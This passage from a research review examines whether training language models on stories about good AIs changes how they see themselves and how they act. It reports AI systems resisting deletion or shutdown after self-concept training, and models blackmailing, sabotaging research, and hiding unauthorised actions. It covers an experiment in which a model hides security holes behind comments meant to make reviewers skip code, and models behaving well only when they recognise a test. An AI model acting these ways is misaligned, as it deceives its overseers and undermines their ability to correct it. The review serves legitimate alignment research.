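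A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme had a more optimistic result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 design extra post-training against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Unlike Anthropic's training on near-copies of the blackmail test, this training improved results in separate audits, perhaps because the agents had to do well on several benchmarks at once. However, it dealt with problems that researchers can already measure, while the appeal of stories is that they might help with problems nobody has thought to test.

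Anthropic's view has become more cautious since May. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This remark covers alignment training as a whole, so it doesn't contradict the experiments with stories, which found an improvement on a limited set of tests. But Claude's training has included those methods since Opus 4.5, and Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

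## Evidence on whether a model applies the stories to itself

A model can learn from stories how a good AI behaves without treating itself as that AI. It would then describe good AIs correctly, and perhaps play one when prompted, but otherwise behave as before. Probes revealed a similar problem in some debiased models, whose answers improved although their representations had hardly changed. The evidence on stories about AI is mixed. Documents can give a model beliefs that it uses and defends, and a new self-description can change its choices. But some lessons seem to be tied to the name "Claude", and what models say about themselves does not reliably predict what they do.

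### Lessons attached to a name

Kutasov and colleagues varied the AI's name in a scenario that gave the model a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the AI was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though the rate was still quite high for Claude. They infer that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that the model partly stopped acting as this character when it had to play another AI. If so, stories about Claude might improve the model's behavior mainly when it is called Claude. This matters because companies that build products on a model often rename the assistant.

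The first stories Anthropic tried were about superintelligent AIs and were meant to help with this by changing what the model expects of AIs other than Claude. Repeating the name comparison after training on these stories would directly test whether they changed those expectations. The name effect also has a less worrying explanation, which is that the model takes an unfamiliar name as a sign that it is playing a part, so it may write what it expects a fictional AI to do.

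After training models on documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues also asked them open-ended opinion questions in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed, which suggests that the models didn't fully identify with Claude. The difference remained after adding conversations in which the assistant gives good answers in line with the constitution, and Claude Opus 4.5 also answered the two forms differently. A model can apparently learn facts about Claude without applying them to itself.

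OLMo, an open model, can respond very differently to prompts about "an AI" and prompts about "you". *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that when asked to write a diary as a fictional AI, OLMo produced 12 entries out of 25 that had something to do with AI. When asked to write one as itself, it produced only one out of 25, and it generally described a human's day. The many human diaries in its training text are enough to explain this, but the result illustrates the risk that stories about AIs will change how a model plays a fictional AI and little else.

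Minder and colleagues had a more encouraging result. In their models, a special marker opens the assistant's turn. When they replaced it with the ordinary word "assistant" during testing, all the models became easy to jailbreak, but their choices in moral dilemmas barely changed. This suggests that the models' values depended much less on the marker than their refusals did. The researchers also removed the direction in the models' representations that produces refusals. This made the models' values worse, but the models that had read the first-person comments from the start of pretraining still had the best values. These were small models, though, and replacing a marker may not have the same effect as replacing a name.

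Another hopeful sign is that Anthropic's models blackmailed less often when they could recall more of the constitution. After training on the documents, these models trained only on a fairly small set of general conversations, so they had little chance to learn separately how to apply the constitution. If they had learned it as facts about somebody else, better recall shouldn't have come with better conduct. This is only a hint, since more training text could explain both, and recall and values don't always improve together. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the models' answers to open-ended questions, and they don't know why.

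### How deeply implanted beliefs go

Researchers have tested more thoroughly whether synthetic documents can make a model believe a false claim about the world. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) define belief loosely, as behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. They described a world in which the claim is true, had a language model write roughly 40,000 documents set in that world, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. One set recommended baking cakes at 450°F with frozen butter, and another taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

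The model then answered multiple-choice and open-ended questions about the claim. In the hardest test, it read descriptions of the true and false versions and reasoned about which was right. In this test, belief in the false version fell as the claims became less plausible. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve a physics problem, but rejected it when comparing the two versions.

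A model's conduct can therefore change while its considered opinion stays the same, which is the reverse of superficial debiasing. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security holes in code and trained it to believe that human reviewers skip any code below a comment like "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added such comments, even though it almost always recognised the claim as false when asked to compare. Putting the claim in the prompt also produced this behaviour, so the behaviour didn't require a deep belief.

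In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to 24 false claims, implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. To see whether the model used a claim in distant contexts, they gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To challenge the belief, they told the model it had just been trained on something false, or had Claude argue against the claim over four turns.

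The documents worked well on most of these tests. The models used the claims in their work, and in debates they often tried to persuade Claude that it was wrong. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. Claims that appeared only in the prompt also influenced distantly related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged.

Probes can compare an implanted belief with a genuine one. Wang and colleagues took the average representation of ordinary true statements, $\bar{r}_{\text{true}}$, and of false ones, $\bar{r}_{\text{false}}$, and scored a new statement with representation $r$ by

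$$r \cdot (\bar{r}_{\text{true}} - \bar{r}_{\text{false}}).$$

The probe gives higher scores to statements that look more like true ones. It tended to classify implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But Slocum and colleagues found that claims in a prompt could also cause this kind of probe to misclassify statements, so passing this test doesn't prove much.

They therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they hadn't touched. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects, then applied it to the remaining one. The probe succeeds if some direction in the representations still distinguishes implanted falsehoods from truths.

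| Kind of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | The harder probe missed every one |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV league | The harder probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges, but the harder probe detected it |
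| Plainly false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and the harder probe detected it |

Detecting a claim with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a statement seems. Synthetic documents also contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe may have been responding to the oddness of the claims rather than to the model's doubt about them.

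A claim that a new model is honest should be fairly easy to implant, because hardly any earlier text contradicts it. A claim that AIs never deceive anyone would contradict much more of the training text and might be as fragile as the false law of gravity. But a model could believe that Claude is honest without being honest itself. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and they point out that many uses in AI safety would require implanting values or whole systems of belief.

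It may also matter whether a belief depends on a label. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept claims that appear in a tagged section of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models gave up these beliefs more easily in long arguments than beliefs from standard document training. The comparison was uneven, because the tagged beliefs had 200 to 500 training documents per claim and the others had 10,000. If the tag was partly responsible for the weaker beliefs, lessons attached to the name Claude could be fragile in the same way.

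Stories about good AIs are also supposed to affect situations they don't describe, but implanted beliefs spread unevenly. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training a model with 3 billion parameters changed related beliefs as expected, but also changed unrelated ones. In a model with 8 billion parameters, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related ones didn't always change. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The training had less effect on their answers as the questions moved further from politics, though it still influenced a task about gender bias.

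### The assistant inside the model

Probing a model's picture of itself requires some idea of where the model represents the assistant. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) made an early attempt to find this in Claude 3 Sonnet. It looked for features (directions that each represent a concept) that became active when someone asked the model about itself. Some of these represented familiar ideas about AI, including AI as a danger to humans. This shows that stories can supply material for a model's picture of itself, but not that the model accepts that picture. The feature for dangerous AI could be active while the model explains that it is trained to be harmless.

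Later work found a direction linked to the assistant as a whole. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that prompts can push a model away from the assistant's end of this direction, and that it can also drift away during some natural conversations. For *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), researchers had models write as various characters, then asked the assistant whether it had written each text. The further a character's representation was from the assistant's, the less often the assistant said it had written that character's text, with a correlation of −0.88.

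Researchers could use these tools to measure how far the assistant is from a trustworthy AI character and from a treacherous one, train the model on stories, and measure again. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for stories about good AIs.

Kumar and colleagues did the closest work, training models on documents about the people who use AI. They fitted a truth probe to the original model and applied it to the trained ones. Each trained model represented its own documents' claims about users as truer than the claims in the other document sets. When they prevented the models from drifting along the assistant axis, most of the differences in belief and trust remained. The documents had therefore changed behaviour mainly in some other way, which checking only that axis would have missed.

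Measuring a model's beliefs can also miss a change in its behavior. In one version of the game with money, the partner was a chatbot user with a good record of returning money. Models trained on documents about helpful users expected around $15 back if they sent all ten of their dollars, and so did models trained on documents about exploitative users. But the models trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, while those trained on exploitative users sent only $3.70.

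### What models say about themselves

Asking a model how it would behave is the simplest way to examine its self-model, but it works badly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured the behaviour of 12 models (counting three of them twice, with and without reasoning) on nine tests, including tests for flattery, lying and cheating. They asked each model to predict how often it would do these things in different situations, and how often "capable AI agents in general" would. The table gives the average correlation between these predictions and the model's actual behaviour.

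| What the model is shown | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AIs in general, and the larger models weren't detectably better at this. But asking about "you" made the answers more flattering. When models were shown only a description, their estimates of their own rate of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a generic AI.

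Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text and present it as a description of themselves. If that is right, stories should change self-descriptions easily, and the change would be weak evidence about behavior. The correlations measure only whether a model can identify the situations in which it behaves worse, so a model could score zero and still correctly describe itself as usually honest.

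When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on their own records, the models got better at the predictions they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved. A model trained this way may therefore partly describe its behaviour from before the training.

Using another AI to judge a model's behaviour can hide a gap between that behaviour and how the model describes itself. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of what they wrote. For a trait close to helpfulness, the correlation was 0.53 when language models did the rating and only 0.18 when people did. Many experiments on stories use AI judges, which is a reason for caution about their results.

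*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides the best evidence that a new self-description can change more than a model's answers about itself. Hao and Ho trained five open models on 1,200 short conversations about what "I" refers to, filtering out any statement of a wish, intention or value. One version of each model learned that it is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Others learned that they are a running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences.

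They then proposed ending one of these things and asked the model to approve or reject the plan. Models that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. The increase was 52 points for models that identified with the running process and 8 points for those that identified with the goal. Across this test and two other measures of what a model would keep, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction. The models often became more willing to give up the things they didn't identify with, so they hadn't simply become more protective of everything.

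The models also applied the self-description to decisions about shutdown. Models that identified with their weights approved a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but 18% of the time if an unrelated model would. The original models approved 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

This is only partial evidence against the prediction that training changes what a model says about itself more than what it does, because the models chose between written options and didn't carry out tasks. It is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's results, because a model can be bad at predicting its own behaviour and still be influenced by what it has learned about itself.

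The result is also a warning for people who write such documents, because the conversations never said that ending is bad. That attitude probably came from the rest of the models' training. Hao and Ho cite a related experiment by Chua and colleagues, in which training models to claim to be conscious also changed their preferences about shutdown and monitoring. This supports the assumption, shared by Suleyman and Anthropic, that a model's self-description affects how it acts.

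### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is in a test may behave well for that reason alone. Let $p$ be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises as tests. Let $m_{\text{test}}$ be its rate of misconduct in those scenarios and $m_{\text{real}}$ its rate in scenarios it takes to be real. The rate that researchers measure is

$$m = p\,m_{\text{test}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{real}}.$$

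Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 60% of the time otherwise. If training on documents raises the share of tests it recognises from 10% to 70%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 54% to 18%, even though the model still misbehaves 60% of the time in situations it takes to be real.

That fall is similar in size to the drop in blackmail Anthropic reported, but there is no evidence that recognition explains Anthropic's result. Anthropic's stories, unlike many of the documents OpenAI used, were not about honeypot tests. The blackmail test was also too recent to be in the pretraining data of Anthropic's models, though a model could still recognize that a scene looks contrived.

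Models may also recognise a scenario as fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude took the blackmail prompt for the start of a story. If so, reading about admirable AIs could change which character Claude plays in such scenes without affecting its behaviour in routine office work that doesn't resemble a story.

Asking models whether they are being tested isn't a reliable check, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect this, so some leading models might have shown low rates of misconduct because they recognised the test. It would be better to find and remove the direction in each model's activations that represents being tested, as Karvonen and Marks did for race in hiring prompts, and then measure misconduct again. If misconduct returned only in the model trained on stories, that model's improvement probably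 depended on recognising the test.

### A retraining test for the self-model

Orgad and colleagues' retraining test for gender bias, in which they replaced a model's last layer, would need some changes to work for a self-model. RoBERTa's last layer only had to choose an occupation. In a model that writes text, the last layer assigns a probability to every possible next word, so replacing it would mean teaching the model to write again. Researchers could instead retrain the last few layers:

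1. Train two copies of a model, one with the stories and one without, and give both the same post-training.
2. Freeze everything except the last few layers of each copy.
3. Train those layers on the same ordinary text and conversations, including older fiction about AI but none of the new stories.
4. Compare how often the two copies misbehave, before and after this retraining.

If the difference between the copies disappeared, the stories probably left little in the frozen layers for the new training to use. If it remained, those layers would account for some of the improvement, though their contribution might be general knowledge of ethics rather than a changed self-model. Running the tests with the AI named Claude, given another name, and left unnamed would help distinguish these two explanations.

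Nobody appears to have run this test. The existing experiments on further training mostly used unrelated material and didn't freeze the earlier layers. Wang and colleagues found that false beliefs survived training on maths, and Tice and colleagues' models still gave good answers after training on multiple-choice questions and code. But when Brazilek and Tidmarsh used documents to teach compassion, the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary instructions. None of these experiments trained the model back towards the old picture of AI.

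Wang and colleagues proposed an even stricter test for future work, which is whether a model can be trained to distinguish its implanted beliefs from its genuine ones. Slocum and colleagues' harder probe does part of this with frozen representations, but only for claims about topics such as golf and gravity. To test a model's picture of itself, researchers would implant true and false statements about the assistant's own conduct.
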